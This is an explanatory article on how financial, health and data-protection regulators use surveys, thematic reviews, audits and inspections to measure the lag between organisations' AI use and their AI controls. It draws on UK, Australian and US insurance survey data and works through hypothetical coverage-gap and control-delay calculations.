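# How regulators' surveys and thematic reviews measure the lag between AI use and AI controls

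## What governance lag is and how regulators look for it

An organisation has a governance lag when its controls on artificial intelligence (AI) fall short of its use of AI or come after it. Controls are meant to keep that use safe and lawful, and include written policies, tests before launch, a person who signs off each decision, and live monitoring of a system's output. If a lender starts scoring loan applicants with a machine-learning model in March but doesn't start monitoring the scores until November, it may wrongly refuse people credit for eight months without noticing. Financial, health and data protection regulators look for such lags by questioning, reviewing and inspecting many organisations at once and publishing what they find.

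### Two delays with similar names

Law also falls behind technology, which scholars call the pacing problem. Legislatures stall, agencies rewrite their rules slowly and courts take years, so some uses of a new technology fall under outdated rules and others under none. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), a study of AI policy proposals, pairs the pacing problem with the Collingridge dilemma: policymakers can still steer a young technology but do not know what it will do, and by the time they know, it is entrenched and hard to change.

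An organisation can have a governance lag even where the law has no pacing problem. Much financial regulation is technology neutral, so a lender owes its customers the same duties whether a clerk or a model assesses their applications. A lender that leaves its model unmonitored has therefore fallen behind rules that already cover the model's use. Conversely, a hospital in a country with no AI statute may test and monitor every AI tool it uses.

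Regulators learn late what organisations are doing. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026), which is about robots and other AI systems with physical bodies, applies the phrase "governance lag" to public institutions. It describes three lags, which are the time until deployment becomes reliably visible to government (observational lag), the time from a verified signal to a substantive official response (institutional lag), and the time until help reaches the workers or regions affected (distributive lag). These lags concern the state rather than a firm's own controls, but two of Liu's proposed measures of observational lag carry over well to surveys of firms. They are how long reports take to arrive and what share of deployments they cover. Liu also warns that a sector can respond quickly to the deployments it sees and still lag badly if it sees only a few of them.

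New legislation can ease the pacing problem, and more frequent reporting can keep a regulator up to date. But governance lag shrinks only when an organisation puts working controls on its AI systems, whatever prompts it to do so.

### Three measures and a firm with 40 systems

The coverage gap is the share of AI systems in use that lack a given working control:

coverage gap = systems in use without the working control ÷ all systems in use

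The control delay is the time between putting a system into use and having a given control work on it:

control delay = date the control starts working − date the system goes into use

The observation delay is a property of the regulator's figures, and shows how old they are when they appear:

observation delay = date of publication − date the data describe

The coverage gap and the control delay are meaningful only for a named control, because a firm might have human sign-off on nearly all its systems and bias tests on hardly any. If a system still lacks the control, the time since launch gives only a minimum for the delay. *Beware the gap* (2024), a review by the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), cites an internal report from one Australian firm, about ten months old, which recorded that a credit-scoring model had no monitoring process. The delay for that control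 was therefore at least about ten months.

A hypothetical lender has 40 AI systems in use on 31 December 2025. Live monitoring works on 26 of them, so the coverage gap for monitoring is 14 ÷ 40, or 35%. Ten of the 26 monitored systems had monitoring from their first day, and the other 16 got it after six months on average. The average control delay for the 26 systems is therefore 16 × 6 ÷ 26, or about 3.7 months. This average understates the lender's delay because it leaves out the 14 systems without monitoring. Those have been running for nine months on average, so the average delay over all 40 systems is at least (16 × 6 + 14 × 9) ÷ 40, or 5.55 months.

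The regulator publishes the lender's figures on 31 October 2026, an observation delay of ten months. ASIC's October 2024 report, which used data from December 2023, had the same delay. If the lender added two unmonitored systems a month during those ten months and changed nothing else, it has 60 systems on publication day, 34 of them unmonitored. Its coverage gap is then 57%, while the published figure is 35%.

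The count of systems can be wrong. If the lender's register lists only 34 systems, and the six missing ones all lack monitoring, the lender will in good faith report a gap of 8 ÷ 34, or 24%. Reviews also differ in what they count. Many count use cases, each of which is one application of AI to one task, and a single system can serve several. A gap counted in use cases can't be compared with one counted in systems, even at the same firm.

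If the regulator had asked only, "Do you have an AI policy?", the lender would truthfully have answered yes, because it adopted one in January 2025. It would have given the same answer whether it monitored all 40 systems or none of them, so the regulator could not have calculated the coverage gap. The regulator could not have calculated the control delay either, because the policy's date is not the date on which monitoring began on any particular system, and the policy may apply only to new systems. The lender's answers can't be used to measure the observation delay, which depends on the regulator's calendar. The regulator would also have learned little from a "no", because some firms monitor AI under older rules that they apply to all their statistical models. To calculate the coverage gap and the control delay, a regulator needs a complete list of systems, the launch date and control start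 date for each, and some evidence that the control works.

### Who the regulators are and what they can compel

Financial supervisors license banks, insurers and other financial firms. Prudential supervisors, such as the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority, watch whether firms can pay what they owe. Conduct supervisors, such as ASIC and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), watch how firms treat their customers. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 allows both British bodies to demand information and documents from the firms they authorise, and to require an outside expert's report, known as a skilled person review. Firms also have good reason to answer informal requests, because they depend on their licences.

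Health care divides oversight between device regulators and inspectorates. Device regulators, such as the US Food and Drug Administration, oversee the makers of products that diagnose or treat patients, and can inspect their factories and records. Inspectorates, such as England's Care Quality Commission, oversee hospitals and clinics, and can enter them and require documents. AI tools do not fit neatly within either remit. A device regulator may have good evidence that a tool worked before its maker sold it, but little evidence about whether a given hospital checks the tool in daily use.

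Data protection authorities can question almost any organisation that handles personal data, in any sector, but only about that data. *Data protection enforcement procedural guidance* (2025), a consultation draft from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes the ICO's powers. The ICO can request a voluntary answer or compel one by sending an information notice, a formal demand for information or documents. It can do this without first opening an investigation, and it can send similar notices to several organisations at once, so the notices can serve as a compulsory survey. Recipients normally have at least 28 calendar days to reply, but in urgent cases the ICO can cut this to as little as 24 hours. It is a crime to knowingly or recklessly give a materially false answer, or to destroy or hide material to avoid producing it. If an organisation fails to comply, the ICO can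 fine it or ask a court to order it to answer. The organisation can appeal to a tribunal, and unless the notice is urgent, it need not answer while the appeal is pending. It can also withhold certain legally privileged material.

An assessment notice goes further, allowing the ICO to enter premises, examine documents and equipment, watch staff process personal data, and interview employees who are willing. The ICO says it is more likely to use this power when the processing is complex, when it needs evidence about technical measures, or when it is assessing similar processing at several organisations and wants to treat them consistently. A review of AI controls could easily meet all three conditions.

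The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gave the ICO two more powers, which the government's *Data (Use and Access) Act factsheet* (2025) summarises. The ICO can now make an organisation commission and pay for an expert report, for instance on a technical matter that the organisation's own documents do not explain. It can also compel a named person to attend an interview and answer questions. The law firm Kingsley Napley likens the expert report to the FCA's skilled person reviews. For AI, the report may be the more useful power, since few regulators have enough engineers to examine a model themselves.

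### From voluntary survey to inspection

The least intrusive tool is a voluntary supervisory survey, a questionnaire that a regulator sends to organisations it oversees and that they are free to ignore. It is cheap and can reach hundreds of firms, but the answers are self-reported and nobody outside the firm has checked them. Firms with weak controls also have the most reason not to reply, and if they don't reply, the survey understates the coverage gap.

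Making the questionnaire compulsory removes most of that non-response and, where false answers carry penalties, some of the carelessness. But the answers are still self-reported, and the person filling in the form may not know about every system, as with the lender whose register missed six. The Jersey Financial Services Commission's *Using questionnaires to support customer complaints thematic examinations* offers a modest remedy by telling firms that the regulator may ask how their boards and managers satisfied themselves that the answers were accurate.

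Survey data also become outdated between editions. If a regulator surveys every 24 months and publishes six months after the date its data describe, the newest available figures are always between six and 30 months old. The Bank of England and the FCA survey AI use in finance every two years, and the Bank talks to firms in between. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) rejected the House of Commons Treasury Committee's accusation that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach, and listed supervisory meetings, roundtables with banks and insurers, a public-private AI consortium and talks with firms outside the Bank's remit. These channels provide more recent information than a survey, but they can't measure a coverage gap because they don't count AI systems.

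A thematic review examines one subject across several organisations, usually through documents and interviews. The FCA's *What we publish* distinguishes it from a "multi-firm review", which looks at a risk or a gap in the regulator's knowledge within a specific set of firms, usually takes less time, and does not aim to reduce a risk across a whole market. Other regulators define the two differently or do not distinguish them, and both methods produce similar evidence. Survey respondents only report that a policy exists, whereas reviewers read it and can ask for the monitoring records that should accompany it.

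In an audit or compliance check, the regulator examines whether a particular organisation meets set requirements and reports its findings to that organisation. The ICO says its audits look for "effective controls in place alongside fit for purpose policies and procedures", which roughly distinguishes working controls from documents. Organisations can request a free audit. The ICO's *Assessment Notice Audit Process Manual* says compulsory audits usually start when colleagues who handle complaints or investigations refer a case involving high risks or repeated failures to conform. Organisations that volunteer may well be better run than average, and those with a record of complaints are probably worse run, so neither group gives a fair estimate of the coverage gap in the whole economy.

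On-site inspection is the most intrusive instrument. Officials watch the system in operation, examine the records and question the people who run it. They can check whether a monitoring alert reaches someone who acts on it, which they cannot confirm from a policy document. The cost limits how many organisations they can visit. The instruments overlap, because an inspection is often one stage of an audit or a thematic review.

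### How a thematic review proceeds

CGAP's *Tool 7*, a guide for conduct supervisors from a financial-inclusion partnership housed at the World Bank, divides a thematic review into nine steps, from defining the topic to following up with firms. There is no fixed standard for how to carry out the steps. CGAP gives the example of complaints handling, which two regulators reviewed quite differently. In 2014 the FCA relied on self-assessment questionnaires from 15 firms and five trade bodies, and on documents it requested. In 2020 Canada's financial consumer agency spent about seven months reading complaint files, interviewing bank employees and commissioning research on 5,000 bank clients. Both count as thematic reviews, so readers can tell little about the strength of the evidence from the label alone.

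The regulator first chooses a theme and justifies it, since a review can take a lot of staff time. The reason may be a jump in complaints, a new rule whose effect the regulator wants to check, or a product it does not yet understand. The regulator then turns the theme into research questions. CGAP warns that vague questions weaken the rest of the review. For example, firms are likely to answer "Do firms govern AI well?" by describing their policies. The regulator can get a number by asking "Which of your systems in use on 31 December had no live monitoring?"

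A regulator's questions determine which tools it uses, and the tools and budget determine how many firms it can cover. CGAP suggests taking at least one firm from each peer group, such as large, medium and small banks, or giving priority to riskier firms. A sample drawn across peer groups provides some information about the sector, while a sample of the riskiest firms, or of those most likely to use AI, shows where problems are but cannot be used to estimate how common they are across the sector. Regulators may also keep the names of the sampled firms confidential, as the Reserve Bank of New Zealand (RBNZ) and New Zealand's Financial Markets Authority (FMA) did when they examined governance at 29 financial firms (RBNZ and FMA, 2023).

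The next step is the information request. The Jersey FSC now routinely sends a questionnaire before its visits and uses the replies to choose which firms to visit. For its 2026 review of customer complaints, it planned to contact the chosen firms by 30 June, visit them in the third and fourth quarters, and publish only after the last visit. That schedule creates an observation delay of more than three months for the questionnaire data, and probably more than six. Because the regulator visits the firms where it expects the most risk, the aggregated questionnaire answers and the inspection findings will describe different groups of firms.

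Reviewers then read a firm's documents before interviewing its people. CGAP advises collecting all documents and data, and asking firms for any clarification, before visiting. The RBNZ's *Thematic reviews* describes the same sequence of in-depth desk analysis, site visits and interviews. In the governance review, RBNZ and FMA read board policies, procedures and records at each firm and then interviewed board members and executives on site. Board members and executives are sensible people to ask about governance in general, but the engineers and front-line staff who would see an alert are the people to ask whether monitoring works on a given AI system. A review that interviews only board members and executives may learn little beyond what is in the policy.

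The analysis can take days or months, after which the regulator may write two reports, an internal one that names firms and a public one that does not. Participants get their own results privately. In its recent *Thematic review on risk management*, which covered nine deposit takers, the Reserve Bank of New Zealand told each participant to study the feedback and draw up an action plan for its weaknesses. It also told every other deposit taker to assess itself against the published findings and be ready to discuss any shortfalls with supervisors.

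The public version may be a full report or a letter to the industry, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Thematic Reviews*. It usually describes good and poor practice without naming firms, though CGAP points out that competitors in a small market often recognise one another anyway. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Frequently Asked Questions for High Cost Credit Providers* explains that the bank raises problems at a single firm directly with that firm and takes regulatory action where appropriate.

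Follow-up is the step that might shrink a governance lag, but it is also the step outsiders see least. Regulators and firms normally keep individual feedback and action plans private. Readers of the public report may learn that some firms had unmonitored systems, but rarely which firms or when monitoring began.

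## Questionnaires sent to banks and insurers

The Bank of England and the FCA surveyed British financial firms about AI in 2019, 2022, 2024 and 2026. They published the latest results on 26 October in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). More firms answered than in any earlier edition. Nearly all of those asked about policies had one, but only about half reported monitoring their AI systems.

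### Who answered in 2026

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), in its June 2026 digest, called the survey voluntary and gave firms from 5 June to 31 July to reply. The law firm Burges Salmon, in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026), said all firms were encouraged to take part and linked to an online form. If the invitation was that open, there is no fixed list of firms asked, so a response rate can't be calculated. The regulators published about three months after the survey closed, a much shorter observation delay than the ten months in ASIC's review.

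The survey drew 196 responses, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), but only 105 firms completed the full questionnaire, which had the detailed questions on AI agents. Firms that don't use AI, which would have had little to report, can account for only about 27 of the other 91, because the survey found that 86% of respondents use AI. At least 64 firms that use AI therefore did not complete the full questionnaire.

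The figures on agents and firm-wide policies describe the 105, which probably have better controls than the 64, because a firm with a dedicated AI governance team can fill in a long form more easily than one without. The opposite could be true in some cases, since a bank with hundreds of systems has far more to report than a small broker with two.

According to DIGIT, the regulators cautioned that the findings are evidence about the participating firms and not a comprehensive assessment. They also warned that changes in the respondents and in the survey's scope limit comparisons with earlier editions.

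### What "using AI" covers

The share of firms using AI was 58% in 2022, 75% in 2024 and 86% in 2026. A firm counts as a user if it has just one AI system, and the definition of AI is wide. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the report on the third edition, defined it as the simulation of human intelligence by machines, including systems whose tasks demonstrate learning, decision-making or problem solving. Gradient boosting models, which combine many small decision trees and are a standard tool for scoring credit and fraud risk, made up 32% of the use cases firms reported that year. Some firms even listed linear models. An insurer could truthfully have answered yes because of one fraud model it had run for a decade.

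The number of systems per firm is more informative, and it varies widely. In 2024 the median firm expected to go from nine use cases to 21 within three years, while the largest UK banks already had a median of 39 and the largest international banks 49. In 2026 almost half of firms reported ten or fewer systems, and the ten firms with the most held 43% of all those reported (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*).

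Because of that concentration, the survey's percentages of systems mostly describe the biggest users. Ten firms, about 5% of respondents, account for more than two-fifths of all systems. Percentages of firms, by contrast, give a small credit broker the same weight as a global bank. Generative AI (models that produce text, images or code) accounts for 56% of systems, but that doesn't mean it makes up half of what a typical firm runs.

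### Agents and how much they may do alone

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and carry out steps towards a goal. Of the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to do so within 12 months. If those plans hold, almost all the firms will have agents by the summer of 2027.

The questionnaire also asked how much autonomy firms allowed their agents. DIGIT gave the results for four levels:

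| What the agents may do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support a person's decision | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

The shares add up to 150%, so firms could report more than one level. The 2% share is two of the 105 firms. Agents at some of the other firms may also act without a person's approval, because nearly half of the firms have agents that act within predefined rules, and such an agent may need no approval while it stays inside them. How safe this is depends on how tight the firm's rules are and whether its monitoring would detect a breach.

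The 2024 edition also has a 2% figure, for the share of use cases with fully autonomous decision-making. The other 2% is a share of firms, so the match is a coincidence and doesn't show that autonomy stayed the same.

Firms mostly used agents for office productivity and writing code. Sixteen per cent used them for automated communications with customers, and 34% either did so or planned to. No more than 9% used or planned to use them to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers. That low figure is reassuring for now, because these are the tasks where an unmonitored mistake would hurt someone fastest.

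### Policies at 94% of firms, monitoring at about half

Of the firms that completed the full questionnaire, 94% had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards. DIGIT reported that only around half had each of three more practical controls: ongoing monitoring, tests for data leakage (the escape of confidential information through a system) and periodic reviews of systems already in use.

If 94% of firms have a policy and about 50% monitor, then at least 44%, or about 46 of the 105, have a policy but don't report monitoring, even if every firm that monitors also has a policy. A question about policies alone would not have identified these firms.

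But the survey doesn't measure the coverage gap, because it counts firms with a control rather than systems with one. A bank that monitors only a few of its systems might well report monitoring, so the share of systems without monitoring could be much higher than half. It could also be lower than half, if the ten firms with 43% of the systems are mostly among those that monitor. The published figures also don't include start dates, so they can't be used to measure the control delay.

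The wording of such a question can greatly affect the answers. In the 2024 edition, for example, the regulators gave firms a list of 16 governance approaches and asked which they used specifically for AI. Firms could tick any number and did not have to link them to particular models. The most common answers were a person accountable for the AI framework (84% of firms using AI), an AI framework or set of principles (82%) and data governance (79%). More than half of firms ticked nine or more.

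"Specifically for AI" is the phrase to watch. A bank that monitors its AI under its general rules for statistical models could leave an AI-specific box blank. On data management, the 2024 questionnaire separated the two, and the difference was large:

| Practice in 2024 | AI-specific | General | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change management | 16% | 71% | 87% |
| Data privacy and security | 19% | 66% | 85% |
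| Data architecture and infrastructure | 16% | 68% | 84% |
| Data ethics, bias and fairness | 34% | 40% | 74% |

A regulator would have found change management at 16% of firms if it had asked only about AI-specific processes, and at 87% if it had accepted any kind. So if the 2026 question on monitoring also said "specifically for AI", some of the half of firms without reported monitoring may monitor their AI through more general controls. The row on bias is the 2024 edition's closest figure for bias controls, but it covers how firms manage data and doesn't show that 74% of them test their models' decisions for unfair results.

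In response to another 2024 question, about metrics for monitoring how well their models worked, 88% of firms using AI named accuracy and related measures, and 72% named robustness and stability. Two years later, half reported ongoing monitoring. Both results can be true, because a firm can measure a model's accuracy once, before launch, and truthfully name accuracy as its metric without continuing to measure it.

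The answers on accountability are also hard to interpret. In 2024, 72% of firms using or planning to use AI held executive leadership accountable for use cases and their outputs, 64% named developers and data scientists, and 57% named the business teams that use the systems. Most firms named three or more accountable people or bodies. This might mean careful oversight at several levels, or that nobody in particular has to act when a model goes wrong. Reviewers who read committee minutes have a better chance of telling which is true than those who rely on a questionnaire. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) collects examples of good and poor practice from such supervisory work.

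### Systems that firms buy in

Firms have less control over an AI system that another company built. The 2024 edition counted a use case as third-party when an outside company did most of the development or deployment. By that measure, third-party use cases made up 17% of the total in 2022, 33% in 2024 and 39% in 2026.

The rise was steeper among the systems that matter most. In the survey, firms rate the materiality, or impact, of each of their own systems as low, medium or high. The 2024 definition covered size, such as the sums of money involved or the number of customers, the model's importance to business decisions, and its potential effect on the firm's solvency and financial performance. This definition leans towards consequences for the firm, so a chatbot that gives bad advice to a few hundred vulnerable customers might reasonably get a low rating.

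Wraight reported that third-party systems made up 53% of high-materiality systems in 2026, up from 35% in 2024. Over the same period, high-materiality systems fell from 16% to about 7% of all systems, although their number grew. The total number of systems must therefore have more than doubled, and firms considered most of the added systems minor.

Combining these figures shows that in 2026 a bought-in system was nearly twice as likely as an in-house one to get the highest materiality rating, whereas in 2024 the two rates were almost equal. In a group of 1,000 systems with the 2026 proportions, about 37 of the 390 bought-in systems (9.5%) would be high-materiality, compared with about 33 of the 610 built in-house (5.4%). However, the 2024 report counted use cases, while coverage of the 2026 edition refers to systems. If firms counted differently in the two years, some of the change is an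 artefact.

Firms say they understand third-party AI much less well than AI they developed themselves. In 2024, when the regulators asked firms how well they understood their AI technologies overall, 46% claimed partial understanding and 34% complete understanding. Firms attributed the shortfall largely to third-party models. The 2026 results are more informative because they separate the two kinds of system, with 77% of respondents claiming deep knowledge of internally developed AI and 24% of third-party AI.

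For bought-in systems, 81% relied on vendor assurance and contractual arrangements. Some firms apparently gave both answers, since 81% and 24% add up to more than 100%. Vendor assurance is what the supplier tells its customer about the product. When a bank relies on it and then fills in a regulator's questionnaire, the bank's self-report rests on the supplier's, and perhaps neither the bank nor the regulator has looked at the model.

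Asked about governance difficulties, 54% of respondents chose applying model risk principles to models from vendors, and 49% chose overseeing systems that third parties provide or materially influence. As major constraints on adopting third-party AI, 40% named security and resilience concerns and 34% named limited transparency. In 2024 firms also expected growing risk from embedded or "hidden" models, which arrive inside other software. Firms can't monitor or report models they don't know about, so the survey probably undercounts the systems that are least likely to have controls.

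The trade body techUK was less concerned, arguing in November 2026 that British finance doesn't need to own its technology as long as it has control and choice. That may be right as industrial policy, but it is hard to control technology without understanding it well, and three-quarters of respondents did not claim deep knowledge of the third-party AI they use.

The Treasury has designated Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as critical third parties, and the Bank, the PRA and the FCA were due to start overseeing them directly on 13 July 2026. The choice of companies is sensible, since the three largest providers account for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. This oversight covers only resilience, however, and Wraight notes that regulated firms remain responsible for their own due diligence and risk management. A bank that buys a credit model,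 for example, must still check whether the model treats applicants fairly.

### Who answered the earlier editions

The response to the British survey has varied a good deal, and so has the way the regulators found their respondents.

| Edition | Firms asked | Responses | Respondents using the technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Almost 300 | 106 | Two-thirds (machine learning) |
| 2022 | 168 | 71 | 58% (machine learning) |
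| 2024 | Not stated | 118 | 75% (AI) |
| 2026 | All firms encouraged | 196, of which 105 in full | 86% (AI) |

The Bank of England's *Machine learning in UK financial services*, the report on the first survey in 2019, warned that existing risks might grow if governance and controls did not keep pace with the technology. The same concern lay behind the later surveys. The law firm Pinsent Masons quoted the organisers' remark that the sample was "skewed somewhat towards larger firms" and noted that 181 firms chose not to take part. Connolly reported in *Bank of England finds two-thirds of industry using machine learning* that the organisers also acknowledged the 106 responses were unlikely to be statistically representative of the industry.

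The table supports them. The drop in reported machine learning use among British firms between 2019 and 2022 is much more likely to reflect a change in who answered, or in what the regulators asked, than a real decline.

The 2022 response rate can be split by regulator. The Bank of England's report on that edition, also titled *Machine learning in UK financial services*, counted 51 responses from the 73 firms the Bank surveyed (70%). The FCA surveyed 95 others. There were 71 responses in all, so only 20 of the FCA's firms (21%) must have replied.

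Both groups' questionnaires were voluntary, so that can't explain the difference. The Bank's group consisted of 48 firms that answer to both regulators, eight operators of financial infrastructure and 17 firms applying for authorisation to take deposits. The applicants had an obvious motive to cooperate. The larger firms also deal with their supervisors regularly and probably have staff whose job is to answer such requests. The FCA oversees many smaller firms that rarely hear from it individually.

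In 2024, 50 of the 118 respondents were UK banks, 19 were insurers and 18 were international banks. The other 31 included non-bank lenders, investment firms and payment companies. Insurers and international banks reported the highest AI use, at 95% and 94%, and financial infrastructure firms the lowest, at 57%. Because use differs so much between sectors, the overall figure can move several points just because a different mix of firms replied.

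### Surveys that ask a different population

The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites an official survey of the wider economy from early 2025, in which 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI, alongside the roughly 75% that the Bank and the FCA found. The official survey grouped estate agents with lenders. It also found that large firms across the economy adopted AI at more than twice the rate of smaller ones, and the Bank and FCA sample includes many large firms. Both figures can be right, because the lower one is closer to the chance that a randomly chosen firm uses AI and the higher one better describes the firms that hold most people's money.

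Financial supervisors elsewhere have found the same effect. FINMA, the Swiss supervisor, surveyed about 400 licensed institutions over the winter of 2024–25 and found that around half used AI or had first applications in development. In August 2025, a Reserve Bank of India committee reported on a survey of 612 supervised entities, many of them small co-operative banks and finance companies. About 21% were using or developing AI. These figures are not a sound basis for ranking the three countries' banks, because the Indian survey covered many small lenders and the British one did not.

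The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) has the broadest design, covering 628 organisations across 151 jurisdictions. *An eye on AI in financial services*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, breaks the sample down into 203 financial technology companies, 149 established financial firms, 146 AI vendors and 130 central banks and other regulators.

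The Cambridge survey covers vendors and regulators as well as firms, so it can compare what suppliers, their customers and supervisors believe about the same risks. The Bank and FCA survey can't do this because it covers only firms. But the Cambridge survey's 352 financial firms average fewer than three per jurisdiction, too few to measure the coverage gap in a particular country. The university centre and its partners also have no authority over respondents, who can decline without worrying about their licences.

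### Compulsory questionnaires for American insurers

American insurers have had less choice about answering. Each state regulates its own insurance market, and the states' chief regulators coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). The association can't compel insurers to answer, so for its AI surveys, groups of states sent a common questionnaire under their own legal authority to examine insurers' market conduct. That authority also keeps individual answers confidential. Nine states took part in the first survey, on motor insurance, and 16 in the one on health insurance. They sent the questionnaires mainly to larger insurers.

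| Line of insurance | Results published | Insurers | Share reporting AI or machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor | December 2022 | 193 | 88% used it, planned to or were exploring it |
| Home | August 2023 | 194 | 70% used it, planned to or were exploring it |
| Life | December 2023 | 161 | 58% used it, planned to or were exploring it |
| Health | May 2025 | 93 | 84% used it |

The motor figure is almost identical to the 86% in the British survey, but it includes insurers that were only planning or exploring AI use, while the British figure counts only firms already using it. A compulsory survey can therefore be a less accurate measure of actual use than a voluntary one if its question is broader.

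Nearly a third of the health insurers reported that they did not regularly test their models for bias. This finding is more useful than one about policies because it concerns whether insurers repeatedly apply a specific control. However, the figure counts insurers rather than models, so an insurer that tests one model in five may report that it tests its models.

Making a survey compulsory mainly changes which firms are in the sample. The 2022 British figures suggest this would make the most difference among the FCA's firms, where an order to respond could bring in the four-fifths that did not reply. It would add fairly little among the Bank's firms, since seven in ten of them answered voluntarily.

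A legal order to answer a questionnaire does much less to make the answers reliable than to make firms reply. An insurer that faces penalties for a false statement may have lawyers draft the narrowest accurate reply, and the order doesn't help it report a model that it doesn't know is inside a vendor's software. Finding such models takes a better question or an inspection by an examiner.

The NAIC has since moved in that direction with its AI Systems Evaluation Tool, a set of standard requests that state examiners can send to insurers. A working group released a draft in July 2025, and twelve states signed up to pilot the tool in 2026. The tool has four parts, in which an insurer counts its AI systems, including those that affect consumers; describes how it governs them; gives details of its high-risk systems; and gives details of the data its systems use.

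The tool differs from the earlier surveys mainly in its count of AI systems, which is the denominator needed to calculate the share that lack controls. Examiners can also ask which of the listed systems have live monitoring or regular bias tests, and check the answers against the insurer's records.

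## Thematic reviews of financial firms' documents and practices

A regulator that reads a firm's own documents can learn things the firm is unlikely to disclose in a survey. One Australian firm, for example, admitted in an internal report that it could not explain how its credit-scoring model reached its scores. Regulators in Australia, Singapore and the UK published findings from such reviews between 2024 and 2026. Only the Australian regulator ASIC counted the firms whose controls lagged behind their AI use, and its count was much lower than the title of its report suggests.

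### How ASIC gathered its evidence

For *Beware the gap*, ASIC asked 23 licensed banks, lenders, insurers and financial advice firms to list every AI use case that affected consumers, directly or indirectly. The firms listed 624 that they were using or developing in December 2023. ASIC also asked for their AI strategies, policies and procedures, and asked about risks, monitoring and future plans. It examined the details of all the use cases at firms that had few, and of a subset at firms that had many.

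In June 2024 it met 12 of the 23 firms to clarify their written answers. For the other 11, it relied on the written answers and documents they supplied.

ASIC chose 23 firms that it thought most likely to be using AI, rather than a sample meant to represent the industry. Even so, two of the firms reported no use case that affected consumers. The review left out back-office functions, investment and trading, and models that help firms comply with laws other regulators administer. A bank's AI for spotting money laundering would probably fall outside the review, because a different agency enforces anti-money-laundering laws.

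The total of 624 is probably too low, because some larger firms put several use cases on one line of the form, and ASIC counted lines unless a firm confirmed its number of use cases. Some firms also gave the date of a model's last update instead of its launch. ASIC reported the earlier date when it had more than one, but if it had only the update date, any control delay calculated from it would be too short.

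Three firms reported more than 100 use cases each, so together they had at least 303 of the 624, or nearly half. Eleven firms had fewer than six each, or at most 55 in total. Standard classification and regression methods, which are fairly old, made up 60% of the use cases in operation. Generative AI made up only 5% of those, but already 22% of the use cases in development.

### How ASIC decided who lagged

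ASIC rated each firm separately on the nature and scale of its AI use and on the maturity of its AI governance. The least mature firms had not considered AI's particular risks and relied entirely on their existing frameworks. Firms in the middle had thought about AI but left much of its governance to individual business units, often with no senior executive accountable for AI overall. The most mature firms had an AI strategy, a committee or council for AI, regular reports to the board, and policies covering AI systems from design to retirement.

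ASIC then compared the two scales:

| | Low governance maturity | High governance maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Significant AI use | 2 firms (governance lagged) | 8 firms (broadly aligned) |
| Low AI use | 9 firms (broadly aligned) | 4 firms (governance led) |

Eleven firms therefore had immature governance, but ASIC counted only two of them as lagging, because the other nine used little AI. This is a sensible way for a regulator to decide which firms to examine first, since a firm that barely uses AI can't do much harm with it. But it doesn't measure the coverage gap, because a firm that monitors neither of its two AI systems has a 100% coverage gap for monitoring and could still be among the nine.

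The share of firms that lag also depends on the denominator. The two laggards are 9% of all 23 firms, but 20% of the ten with significant AI use, the only firms that could lag on this test. ASIC gave no cut-off for "significant" use or "high" maturity, so an outsider can't repeat the classification. Counting one borderline firm differently would change the number of laggards by half.

Both lagging firms were relatively small, and neither was using or developing generative AI. The eight firms with heavy use and mature governance had 18 of the 22 generative use cases in operation and 23 of the 26 in development. So ASIC found the lag in smaller firms' use of older kinds of model, though much of its warning was about generative AI.

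### The title and the count of two

In the foreword to *Beware the gap*, ASIC's chair, Joseph Longo, wrote of "the potential for a governance gap", and the accompanying press release also warned that a gap could emerge. Both are more cautious than the report's title, which suggests that the gap already exists across the industry.

But in its press release, ASIC reported a more striking statistic, that nearly half of the firms had no policy that considered fairness or bias. This is correct, since 12 of the 23 had AI policies, guidance or checklists that mentioned fairness or a related idea such as discrimination, which leaves 11 without. Only ten had written requirements or principles on telling consumers about AI, which leaves 13 without. ASIC's own comparison found that two firms had fallen behind, but a news story that opens with either number makes it look as if around half had.

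The policy counts are weak evidence of lag because they could understate or overstate it. Some of the 12 firms had only general principles on fairness, and ASIC could not tell how staff were supposed to apply them. Some of the 11 may have had hardly any models for which bias was a serious concern.

The evidence better supports ASIC's concern about the future. Fourteen firms planned to use more AI over the following 12 months. Thirteen of those were also improving their governance or planning to, but only one appeared to have finished the improvements before the expected growth. If AI use grows faster than governance improves, a firm that ASIC called aligned will start to lag even if its governance gets no worse. These were only plans, and some firms may have improved their governance before expanding their AI use, even if they hadn't expected to.

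### What firms said when ASIC asked again

ASIC asked each firm to set out the risks it had identified for each use case. Very few firms raised algorithmic bias (systematic errors that treat one group of people unfairly) or indicated that they actively tested for it. When ASIC then asked specifically about bias, more firms showed that they had considered it and taken some action, but one indicated that it did not test for bias.

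The change in the answers is a reason to be cautious about relying on questionnaires, especially as regulators usually have only one chance to word a supervisory survey. The firms may have had controls that they hadn't thought to mention, or a pointed question from a regulator may have led them to describe fairly thin controls more favourably.

Most firms told ASIC that most of their models had a "human in the loop", but they also used this phrase to mean different things. At some firms, a person made each decision with the model's output in front of them. At others, the person handled only the exceptions, helped train the model, or tested it from time to time. All these firms could have answered yes to a yes-or-no survey question about whether they had a human in the loop.

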